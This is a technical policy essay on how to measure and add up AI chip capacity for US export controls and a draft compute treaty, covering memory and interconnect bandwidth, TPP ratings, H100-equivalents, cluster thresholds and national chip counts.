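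H100: 16 gigabytes ÷ 3,350 gigabytes per second = 4.8 milliseconds, or 209 tokens per second

H200: 16 gigabytes ÷ 4,800 gigabytes per second = 3.3 milliseconds, or 300 tokens per second

The arithmetic takes far less time. Each weight needs one multiply-accumulate, so a token takes 16 billion operations, which either chip can do in 0.016 milliseconds. The H100's multipliers are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

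The H200's faster memory gives no advantage, however, in training the same model. Training takes six operations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb, so a batch of 16,384 tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 16,384 = 7.9 × 10^14 operations. Either chip would need 0.79 seconds for this at peak speed. In that time, the H100's memory could deliver about 2,660 gigabytes, or the whole set of weights 166 times over, so it easily keeps up. In practice, training needs more memory than one H100 has, so engineers would spread the model over several chips, but the comparison stays the same as long as the links between them keep up.

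A busy server narrows the gap between the two kinds of work, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for many users. With 16-bit weights, serving one user takes one operation per byte read, so the H100 would need about 295 simultaneous users to reach its ridge point.

It runs out of memory well before that. For each conversation, the chip also stores a cache of intermediate results from the earlier text, which it can't share between users. In a model with 32 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token, the cache for a conversation of 4,096 tokens takes up:

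2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 537 megabytes

The 80-gigabyte H100 runs out of memory at 119 such conversations. At that point it reads about four times as much cache as weights for every round of tokens, so the H200 keeps its lead even under heavy load. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that the H100 has a higher ridge point than the A100, which means memory bandwidth limits more of text generation.

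### Links between chips

The links between chips set a third limit. When several chips share a model, they also have to exchange results, so the task takes at least as long as the slowest of computation, memory access and communication. Links are slower than memory. In a group of eight B200s, memory delivers a total of 64 terabytes per second while the links carry 14.4, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*.

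How much slow links hurt performance depends on how developers divide the work. Under tensor parallelism, they split each matrix multiplication across several chips, which exchange partial results in every layer. Under pipeline parallelism, they give each chip a different set of layers, so a chip only passes on its finished output. Slower links hurt tensor parallelism much more, and developers can partly avoid the slowdown by switching to pipeline parallelism.

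### US limits on bandwidth, 2022 to 2026

US officials first set a threshold for interconnect bandwidth in the October 2022 rule in the Federal Register (2022). The rule controlled a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions. It excluded traffic to "volatile memories", a category that includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it did not limit the speed of a chip's memory.

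NVIDIA only had to get under one of the two limits. The A100 transferred exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and a Reuters story in FX Empire reported in November 2022 that the new A800 transferred 400. NVIDIA said the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". The H800 followed, with its links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), the makers of these chips left peak processing performance unchanged.

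The cut made training harder but did not prevent it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how DeepSeek adapted its training to the H800. Its engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training and overlapped the chips' communication with their calculations. Each eight-GPU server also had eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost bandwidth. DeepSeek had unusually good engineers and could design its model around the hardware, so the same cut might have hindered another developer more.

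By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. Its new rule dropped the interconnect bandwidth limit in favour of performance density. In a summary, the Bureau says the rule removes interconnect bandwidth as a parameter, but in a reply to a commenter in the rule itself, it says it "retains this parameter". The new control thresholds contain no bandwidth figure.

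NVIDIA then did the reverse with the H20, cutting arithmetic throughput to about a seventh of the H800's but keeping the memory fast. The H20-3e has more memory bandwidth than an H800 and a ridge point of only 31, so its few multipliers are much easier to keep supplied with data. This explains how the H20 can generate text faster than an H100 even though the H20's TPP is only 2,368.

The choice of measure greatly changes the count for a large fleet. In 2025, IFP counted Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. By TPP, these equal about 194,000 H100s. But the H20 generates text 20 percent faster than the H100, so by that measure they equal 1.56 million H100s, eight times as many.

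IFP argued that export controls should cover such chips because developers now use text generation to build models as well as to serve users. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many trial answers and is rewarded for the good ones. *EfficientRollout* identifies writing these answers as the main cause of delay. Memory bandwidth therefore matters even for a treaty that aims only to limit training.

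IFP suggested adding memory bandwidth to the export-control parameters. The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security does so for licence reviews, pairing its TPP limit of 21,000 with a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on "total DRAM bandwidth". DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the dense, fairly cheap type of memory used in HBM stacks and ordinary computer memory. The rule defines two kinds of bandwidth:

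- Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which the chip exchanges data with DRAM, whether the DRAM is inside the package or outside it.
- Interconnect bandwidth is the combined rate, in both directions, over all the chip's inputs and outputs, except for traffic to other chips in the same package.

If a chip reaches distant DRAM over a network, the exporter may leave that traffic out of the DRAM figure only if the interconnect figure includes it, so that the traffic is counted at least once.

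The exporter must declare the chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, amount of DRAM in the package and peak power, and an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications. Only TPP and DRAM bandwidth have limits. The H200 is within both limits, but the B200 exceeds them, with a TPP of 36,000 and a DRAM bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

Two features of the rule would cause trouble in a treaty. The memory limit applies only to chips that already need a licence, so a chip with a TPP below 1,600 would be exempt even with extremely fast memory. The interconnect definition also favours makers who put more silicon in each package, because it counts links between separately packaged chips but not the fast link between the two dies of a Blackwell Ultra.

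Huawei gives its network speeds in one direction, while the US definition adds both directions. Copying each maker's figure into a treaty register could therefore understate Huawei's bandwidth by half relative to NVIDIA's.

### Chips that keep their working data on the die

A limit on DRAM bandwidth assumes that chips keep their weights in DRAM. Cerebras wafers and the language processing units (LPUs) of Groq, an American chip company, instead use static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits among the computing circuits on the die. SRAM is much faster than DRAM but takes up more silicon per byte. Groq's newer LPUs read their SRAM at about 150 terabytes per second, almost 19 times the B200's memory bandwidth, and have no HBM.

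The wafer's on-chip bandwidth is higher still. If each of the WSE-3's 900,000 cores reads only 8 bytes from its own memory on each tick of a 1 GHz clock, the wafer reads 7.2 petabytes per second, more than 2,000 times as much as an H100. If its dense TPP is 250,000, the lower figure used earlier, it can perform 15,625 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which puts its ridge point at about 2 operations per byte. When generating text for a single user, the wafer could then use nearly half of its peak speed, while an H100 can use about a third of 1 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but no plausible change to them would close the gap.

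A smaller chip with on-chip memory and a TPP just below 21,000 would stay within both limits of the January 2026 rule, even if it generated text many times faster than the H200.

The weakness of wafer-scale chips is their memory capacity. DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits. Storing them takes 9 H100s or 6 Ascend 910Cs, but 16 wafers with 44 gigabytes each. If the weights are stored outside the wafer, the connection to that memory may limit the wafer's speed instead.

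Adding SRAM bandwidth to the definition would credit GPUs and Ascend chips with bandwidth that is often of little use, because their SRAM caches are too small to hold a large model. A more neutral measure would be the rate at which a chip can repeatedly read a data set of a fixed size, such as 100 megabytes, 10 gigabytes or 100 gigabytes, wherever the data is stored. At 10 gigabytes, an H100 would be scored on its HBM bandwidth and a wafer on its SRAM bandwidth. At 100 gigabytes, both would have to fetch some data over external connections. For chips with very little memory, the parties would have to test a linked group instead.

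### Comparing CloudMatrix 384, NVL72 and a TPU pod

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares Huawei's CloudMatrix system with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The memory totals in the next table are the per-chip figures multiplied by the number of chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) puts the power of 42 CloudMatrix systems at about 23 megawatts, or roughly 550 kilowatts each. Patel and colleagues estimate that the Huawei system needs 4.1 times as much power as the NVL72, and the NVL72's power is calculated from that ratio.

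| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16, including 4 for switches | 1 |
| Links | Optical, through switches | Copper, through switches |
| Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Aggregate TPP | 4.8 million | 2.9 million |
| Memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 terabytes per second | 576 terabytes per second |
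| Power | about 550 kilowatts | about 134 kilowatts |

One Blackwell GPU has more than three times the TPP of a 910C, but Huawei's CloudMatrix system has about 1.7 times the TPP of the NVIDIA rack, twice the memory bandwidth and over three times the memory. To achieve this, the system needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back, and uses about 2.5 times as much power per operation as the NVIDIA rack.

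In return, every chip can reach every other at nearly full speed. Each server holds eight chips, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3 percent lower than within a server, with less than a microsecond of added delay. This especially helps mixture-of-experts models, because any chip may have to send a token to an expert on any other.

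A Google TPU pod is much larger and uses a different layout. An Ironwood superpod has up to 9,216 chips in a three-dimensional grid, where each chip connects directly to six neighbours and passes along data meant for chips further away. This works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as engineers can often arrange for training. It is less efficient when any chip may need to send data to any other. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 8 chips that wraps around at the edges, a message to a random chip crosses six links on average. Each chip has six links, but each message uses capacity on about six, so a chip can send random traffic at only about the rate of a single link.

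A declared interconnect bandwidth of, say, 1,000 gigabytes per second per chip would therefore mean different things in the three systems. A treaty register would need to list each chip's bandwidth, the number of chips linked together, and the layout of the links. Completing the same table for the TPU pod would also require the chip's dense rate and the pod's power draw.

Layout appears to matter for training even when TPP stays the same. The Chinese company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, in groups of up to 48 machines with fast internal links. According to Cunningham, Meituan credits this layout with raising training speed by about 30 percent.

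LongCat also weakens a claim by ChinaTalk, which imagines two countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. The first has 1.55 million chips, many of them powerful and closely linked, while the second has about 7 million mostly weak ones. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first could train the next generation of leading models, and that adding chips would not make up the difference. The second country would certainly lose time to communication. But Meituan's run, though smaller than the largest American ones, suggests that enough weak chips on good networks can overcome much of this disadvantage.

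### The Ascend 910C at 60 percent of an H100

The DeepSeek test that commentators often cite as a measure of Huawei's chips in practice is thin evidence for a conversion rate between Chinese and US chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*, the 910C reached 60 percent of an H100's performance at inference (running a finished model). The article doesn't specify the model, the number format or the number of simultaneous users, and TrendForce's account draws on a report by AGI Hunt rather than on a technical paper from DeepSeek.

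Judging by TPP, the 910C should achieve more than 60 percent of an H100's performance. Its estimated TPP of 12,032 is 0.76 times the H100's. The CloudMatrix total in Patel and colleagues works out to 781 trillion operations per second per chip, which gives a TPP of 12,500 and a ratio of 0.79.

The 910C has 0.76 to 0.79 of the H100's peak speed and 0.96 of its memory bandwidth. Under the roofline model, with equally good software and no delay from links, its relative speed on any task should fall between these ratios, close to 0.96 for text generation with few users and close to 0.76 for heavy arithmetic. A result of 0.60 is below this range, so neither arithmetic nor memory bandwidth can explain it. The most likely reason is immature software. Tom's Hardware says that hand-tuned code could improve the result, and *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026)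 found that the Ascend version of a popular serving program had only some of the NVIDIA version's features.

Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow later got results inside the range. Running DeepSeek-R1 on a CloudMatrix system, they processed 5,655 prompt tokens per second on each 910C chip, compared with a published 6,288 for the H100, a ratio of 0.90. For generating text, the figures were 1,943 and 2,172, or 0.89. The H100 served 128 conversations at a time while the 910C served 96, and Huawei has an interest in a good result. But the improvement is what one would expect from better software on the same chip.

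The number of tokens per second also depends on how long each token is allowed to take. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, the 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, it could serve only 8 conversations at a time and generated 538 tokens per second. The choice of time limit for a treaty benchmark could therefore change the result by more than a factor of three.

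Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, convert the 60 percent into an arithmetic speed by applying it to the H100's theoretical peak. The result is 593 trillion operations per second, about 80 percent of the 910C's own peak. This probably overstates the 910C's speed, because they also report that the H100 itself reached only 700 to 750 trillion in tests of matrix multiplication. If the 60 percent compares measured speeds, the 910C reached 420 to 450 trillion, or less than 60 percent of its peak. An inference test may also be a poor measure of arithmetic speed, since memory often limits how fast inference runs.

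For newer chips, the ratio varies even more with the task. Cunningham estimates that the GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 has about twice the memory bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, generates text about three times as fast and trains models eight to ten times as fast. A B300 has 6.75 times the TPP of an Ascend 950. These estimates come from an engineering model rather than tests on matched systems, but they suggest that TPP understates Huawei's capacity for text generation and overstates its current capacity for training. Part of the training gap comes from software and equipment failures, which Huawei could reduce without making new chips.

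### How a treaty could treat bandwidth

The parties could ignore bandwidth and count only TPP. This is simple and suits a treaty about large training runs, where arithmetic matters most. But it favours states whose chips have high memory bandwidth relative to their TPP. China's H20s would use little of its allowance relative to the amount of text they can generate, and the same would be true of an American fleet of chips with on-chip memory. Both sides would also have a reason to order more such chips.

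Adding a bandwidth threshold would cover some of these chips, but NVIDIA needed only about a month to bring out a chip under the 2022 limit. A threshold can also affect makers in unintended ways. Blablová and Rahman list interconnect bandwidth as 540 gigabytes per second for Huawei's 910C and 900 for NVIDIA's H100, so the 2022 limit of 600 would exempt the 910C, although Huawei links 384 of them into one system. A much lower interconnect limit would cover Huawei and Google, whose designs depend on linking many chips, but might miss a wafer that does most of its communication internally. A limit on DRAM bandwidth would favour Cerebras and Groq.

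Another option is to combine arithmetic and memory into one score, which gives negotiators a single number to limit. The trouble is that the result depends heavily on the formula. Relative to an H100, the H20-3e has 0.15 of the arithmetic and 1.43 of the memory bandwidth. A simple average of the two is 0.79. If the score instead reflects the time needed for a job that an H100 would split evenly between arithmetic-limited and memory-limited work, it is:

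1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.15 + 0.5 ÷ 1.43) = 0.27

Under these formulas, 1.3 million chips could count as either about 350,000 H100s or more than a million. China would prefer the lower score for its H20s, and the United States the higher one.

Even the more careful score of 0.27 is too low when a state owns both chips, because the state can give each chip the work that suits it. Suppose an H100 does only training and an H20-3e mostly generates text, with a little training when it would otherwise be idle. On the same evenly split job, the pair does as much work as 2.08 H100s, but their scores add up to only 1.27.

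The remaining option is to count TPP and record memory and links separately. States would declare each chip's memory capacity, its read speed at a few fixed data sizes, and the speed and layout of its links. The January 2026 rule already requires exporters to provide several of these figures, so the burden on makers would be modest. No maker would gain from the choice of a formula, and the parties could later add a limit on total memory bandwidth if text generation became the greater concern. But the parties would have to argue about several numbers instead of one, and a state could stay within its TPP limit while rapidly adding memory.

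A separate record should also include HBM that isn't yet attached to an AI processor. Patel and colleagues reported that HBM was reaching China in packages with a cheap logic die, and that buyers could remove the memory and use it elsewhere. Such a package has almost no TPP. They also estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. A register of finished AI chips would not show these stacks.

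## Adding up a mixed data centre or a national fleet

Once every type of chip has a rating, a treaty office can add up the chips in a building or a country. US export law uses aggregate TPP:

aggregate TPP = sum, over all chip types, of (number of chips × TPP per chip)

Researchers more often use H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = sum, over all chip types, of (number of chips × peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

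The second formula also needs a number format, and researchers choose different ones. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which explains Epoch AI's estimates, uses each chip's highest speed in any format of 8 bits or more, divided by the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 has about 66 percent of that speed, so about 1.5 of them make one H100-equivalent.

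The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824. The two measures give the same count for an H100 but not for NVIDIA's B300, whose 4-bit units raise its TPP. A thousand B300s count as about 2,275 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed and 3,412 by TPP. The parties would have to remove one of the two measures from the definition.

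The draft uses the figure 15,824 for both the TPP of one H100 (989 trillion operations per second times 16 bits) and the combined 16-bit speed of 16 H100s in trillions of operations per second (989 times 16 chips). An official who copied the number without its unit could be wrong by a factor of 16.

### The US limit of 12,000,000

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network.

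The rule that took effect on 19 November narrows that gap. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

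The requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived, if the data centre later takes on such customers. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The next table converts the limit into hardware. The Huawei rows are only for scale.

| Hardware | TPP each | Number that makes 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 15,832 | 758 |
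| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 5,068 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell GPU in the GB200 | 40,000 | 300 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 to 12,500 | 960 to 997 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 1,500 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 250,000 to 2,000,000 | 6 to 48 |

The limit applies to the computing power that a data centre supplies to these customers, not to everything it has installed. A site with 10,000 H100s could rent 757 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the limit. The limit also ignores how long the chips are rented. A company that rents 757 H100s all year can do far more computation than one that rents 800 for a week, but only the second exceeds the limit of 12,000,000.

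It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster describes computing power supplied "to or for companies" in the listed places, while Wiley's summary describes power supplied to "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at the same site, each gets about 7.9 million TPP, for a total of about 15.8 million. A treaty would need to specify whether it limits the amount per customer or the total.

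The rule also counts "linked data centers" together, so operators can't avoid it just by spreading chips over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the term covers sites whose connections let them pool their hardware, divide up the work and keep copies of each other's data "as a unified whole", even if the links are purely digital. The test depends on how the operator runs the sites and sets no distance or bandwidth threshold. Almost every large cloud company connects its data centres somehow, so a company's whole network could count as one site under a strict reading. Under a lenient reading, two sites that train a model together might be counted separately as long as they don't copy each other's data. The law firm advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for affected customers separate. It also names the method of adding up sites as a key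 issue for public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

### The country allocations that never applied

An earlier US rule would have used aggregate TPP much more widely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, gave many countries a total allocation of TPP. It also let exporters send smaller amounts without a licence, up to a yearly maximum for each recipient. According to JD Supra, exporters using that exception had to notify the Bureau before any shipment of 3,200,000 aggregate TPP (about 202 H100s) or more.

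The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, so no country ever had to stay within its allocation.

The accounting still matters because a treaty with national limits could run into the same problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQ explained that chips exported under an ordinary licence counted against the host country's allocation. But if a company got advance approval from the Bureau for its data centres in that country, it received its own allocation, and its later chips stopped counting against the country's. Chips for companies with a worldwide approval didn't count either. A country could therefore have used only half its allocation while its territory held several times that amount. This was defensible for export control, since the Bureau trusted the approved companies, but treaty partners would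 want to know how much compute was in the country, whoever owned it.

### Covered clusters in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues set a much lower limit, for a different purpose. Their draft requires states to declare every "covered chip cluster", defined as one exceeding 16 H100-equivalents (a TPP of 253,184), and open it to monitoring, but doesn't cap a country's total. The US limit, equivalent to 758 H100s, is 47 times higher. The draft's ban on training runs begins at 10^24 operations. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization, as the draft does, 758 H100s would complete a run of that size in about 15 days, compared with two years for 16 H100s.

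The limit of 16 is a compromise with what inspectors can find. According to the draft's commentary, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. The commentary describes the difficulty at 1,000 chips as uncertain and says the search is likely to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals. Scher and colleagues say that it might have to fall to 8.

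The threshold might have to fall much further if research continued. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, fewer than two H100s could do in two years what takes 16 today. This is one reason they want to restrict AI research as well as hardware.

A cluster is also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Clusters of Huawei chips often exceed this limit before the TPP limit. An Ascend 910C has about 128 gigabytes, so 11 of them exceed the memory limit, while it would take 22 to exceed the TPP limit. Those 11 chips have the arithmetic capacity of only about 8 H100s. Under the TPP limit alone, a cluster of 106 H20s would go unmonitored, but if each has at least as much memory as an H100, the memory limit covers any cluster of more than 16.

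The two tests give no clear answer for wafers. If skipping zeros accounts for a factor of eight in the advertised speed of a Cerebras WSE-3, one wafer has a TPP of 250,000, just under the limit. Its 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory are also far below the 1,280-gigabyte limit, so it would escape monitoring unless the parties also counted the separate memory system that stores the weights. If skipping zeros only doubles the speed, the same wafer counts as 63 H100s, well over the compute limit.

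The draft groups chips by more physical criteria than the US rule does. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on a task together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. An inspector can measure link speed, which is an advantage over "a unified whole". Their examples of covered clusters include three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building, a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer.

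The draft counts training differently from hardware. For a training run, it uses the higher of two totals: the number of 16-bit-equivalent operations, or the number of operations in whatever format the developer used. So a 4-bit operation counts in full toward the ban, while TPP gives it only a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one. Leaving memory aside, the TPP limit allows four unmonitored B300s, which would reach 10^24 operations in about 14 months at 50 percent of their 4-bit speed. If the limit is based on 16-bit speed, it allows seven, which would get there in eight months. Both times are well short of the two years that the limit on clusters is supposed to guarantee.

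### One data centre in three units

Suppose an operator in a third country rents a whole data centre to one Chinese company. The data centre contains 300 H100s, 400 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, 500 Google TPUs and four Cerebras wafers. This example includes all of them, setting aside the legal question of whether Huawei's chips would count toward the US limit.

The ratings assume that the Ascend 950, which does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, runs at half that speed at 16 bits. They use the TPU in the JAX programmers' guide, at the lower reading of 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and assume its speed doubles each time the bit length halves, down to 4 bits. They also assume that the wafers' dense rate is one eighth of the advertised speed and that the wafers gain nothing from formats below 16 bits.

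| Hardware | Number | Aggregate TPP | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | H100-equivalents at each chip's narrowest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 300 | 4,749,600 | 300 | 300 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 400 | 3,200,000 | 202 | 404 |
| Google TPU | 500 | 1,600,000 | 101 | 202 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 4 | 1,000,000 | 63 | 32 |
| Total | 1,204 | 10,549,600 | 666 | 938 |
| US limit | | 12,000,000 | 758 | 758 |

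The data centre is 12 percent below the limit in both aggregate TPP and 16-bit H100-equivalents. The two units give the same result because none of the four chips has a higher TPP at short bit lengths than at 16 bits. The results would differ if the data centre contained B300s.

In the last column, the data centre is 24 percent over the limit. Its chips haven't changed, but the Ascends and TPUs now get full credit for 4-bit operations, while the H100s are rated at 8 bits. The wafers' share halves because their 16-bit speed is now divided by the H100's 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's method, which doesn't count formats below 8 bits, gives a total of 635.

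The ratings matter as much as the unit. The next table changes one input at a time and gives the new aggregate TPP.

| Change | Aggregate TPP | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 million | No |
| H100s are the slower PCIe version | 9.4 million | No |
| H100s' general cores count too | 11.2 million | No |
| TPU speed is 400 trillion, not 200 | 12.1 million | Yes |
| Skipping zeros doubles the wafers' speed | 13.5 million | Yes |
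| H100s' speed includes sparsity by mistake | 15.3 million | Yes |
| Wafers count at their advertised speed | 17.5 million | Yes |

Only four of the 1,204 items are wafers, but they affect the total most, changing it by 7 million between their lowest and highest ratings. The data centre exceeds the limit if skipping zeros speeds up the wafers by a factor of less than about 3.3, and only Cerebras knows whether it does. An inspector with one day at this site should probably measure a wafer's speed instead of checking the GPUs.

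Whether the data centre is rated at 635 or 938 H100-equivalents would not matter under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because both figures are far above its threshold of 16. Disputes would instead be about small installations, such as a single wafer-scale chip at a university.

### Comparing national totals

For a whole country, the biggest uncertainty is often which chips it has and how many. Take again the two states from the opening example, one with 60,000 NVIDIA GPUs, 20,000 TPUs and 200 wafers, and the other with 150,000 Ascends. If the GPUs are all H100s, the first state has between 1.06 and 1.28 billion aggregate TPP, depending on the ratings of the TPUs and on whether skipping zeros multiplies the wafers' speed by two or eight. The second state's total depends on the model of Ascend:

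150,000 × 4,480 = 0.67 billion, if they are 910B4s

150,000 × 8,000 = 1.20 billion, if they are 950s

150,000 × 12,032 = 1.80 billion, if they are 910Cs

So even if nobody disputes the formula, the second state could have well under two thirds of the first state's capacity or clearly more capacity than the first state.

Real estimates of Huawei's output have the same problem. According to You and colleagues, SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would make 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs in 2025, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000 Ascend chips, though it may have counted only chips made entirely within China. At the middle of the speed ranges that You and colleagues use, SemiAnalysis's projection comes to about 570,000 H100-equivalents and Bernstein's to about 400,000. The Commerce Department's figure comes to about 160,000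 at most.

The uncertainty about speed is much smaller. You and colleagues assume that the 910C performs 780 to 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a spread of less than 3 percent, and that the 910B performs 280 to 400 trillion. They simulate many combinations of speeds and quantities, and estimate Huawei's output at 180,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 530,000 for 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the 2025 figure lies between 450,000 and 620,000. That range seems narrow compared with the spread of the analysts' projections. It rests on a judgment that SemiAnalysis, which gives far more detail than the others, is closest to the truth.

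American fleets are no easier to estimate. According to the same documentation, Amazon had deployed between 2 and 3 million Trainium2s by the end of 2025. The difference between those figures equals about 670,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the combined compute of all the chips Huawei is thought to have made that year.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026) put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, measured at 8 bits. That is about 240 billion in aggregate TPP if each chip's TPP is the same in its best format as at 8 bits. The aggregate is somewhat higher because B300s have a higher TPP in their best format than at 8 bits. Epoch's total covers NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not Cerebras or Huawei's Chinese competitors.

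A treaty would also need a common reporting date, because the total is growing fast. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have states update their registers of chips at least every 90 days. At the recent pace, the world's stock grows by about 27 percent in that time, so two states with the same capacity could appear to differ if they report a few weeks apart.

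### Server processors and gaming cards

TPP applies to any chip that multiplies and adds, whether or not anyone would call it an AI chip. Some ordinary server processors (CPUs) now contain small matrix units. Imagine one with 128 cores, each performing 2,048 8-bit operations per tick of a 2.5 GHz clock:

128 × 2,048 × 2.5 ÷ 1,000 = 655 trillion operations per second

655 × 8 = 5,243 TPP

This CPU would have a higher TPP than NVIDIA's A100. Two of these CPUs in a server with eight H100s would add about 8 percent to the total, which is tolerable. But 49 of them in a bank's computer room would exceed the threshold of 253,184 TPP and make the room a covered cluster, even if it only processed payments.

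Scher and colleagues accept this in principle. They see no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so their draft requires monitoring for any hardware above the limit that someone could set up to train or run AI. Applied literally, this rule would cover CPUs like the one above, and so a large share of the world's ordinary data centres. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, by contrast, includes no CPUs. Leaving CPUs out of the total seems sensible for now, because they are a slow and expensive way to train a model, but the parties should record them in buildings that also hold AI chips. The draft makes this easier by asking states to keep other computers out of AI facilities where they can.

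Gaming cards are harder to dismiss because they use much the same technology as data-centre GPUs. The US export rule exempts those with a TPP below 4,800. Ten million cards rated at 4,700 would need no licence under it, but their aggregate TPP would be 47 billion, equivalent to 3 million H100s and a fifth of Epoch AI's world total.

Almost none of that capacity could be used for one large training run, because the cards are in homes with slow internet connections. Counting them in a national total would mislead more than it informed, and would favour countries where few people play computer games. But a room with 54 of the cards exceeds the draft's limit for a cluster. Counting gaming cards by the room and ignoring single ones would catch the useful concentrations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves out all gaming cards because it covers only "dedicated AI accelerators".

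### Chips in storage and chips nobody can place

Whether a stored chip counts depends on what the total is for. It supplies no computing power to a customer, so it adds nothing under the November 2026 rule. It does count under the draft treaty, since chips in the same place form a cluster even if nobody has plugged them in. Scher and colleagues also treat broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and they forbid salvaging parts without permission. Counting these chips will overstate a state's capacity a little, but excluding them would let a state declare 50,000 chips defective and repair them later.

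Estimates based on sales can't separate stored chips from working ones. You et al. warn that their AMD figures cover chips produced and sold, which customers may not have switched on yet. Their Amazon count includes chips bought for a large campus in Indiana, though nobody had yet confirmed that all of them were running.

Sales figures also don't show who controls a chip. Amazon owns an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2s, equal to about 870,000 H100s, on two campuses it built for the AI company Anthropic. A list of owners would put them under Amazon and a list of users under Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* keeps use separate from ownership for this reason. Similarly, if a Chinese company rents 700 H100s in Malaysia, they count toward Malaysia by location and toward China by use, and a treaty that added up both lists would count them twice. Location is the better basis for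 a national total, because inspectors can visit a building, while a rental contract can change overnight. States could list large foreign customers beside that total.

Epoch AI also maintains a database that uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where the chips are. The estimates are least reliable for smuggled chips, which worry governments most, because smugglers don't declare them accurately.

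In theory, the parties could find hidden chips by subtracting what states had declared from everything factories had made, then looking for the rest. If factories had made 15 million H100-equivalents and states declared 13.5 million, 1.5 million would be missing, about twice Huawei's estimated output for 2024 and 2025 combined. But with today's estimates, part of such a gap could be error, because the figure for Amazon's Trainium2s alone is uncertain by 670,000.

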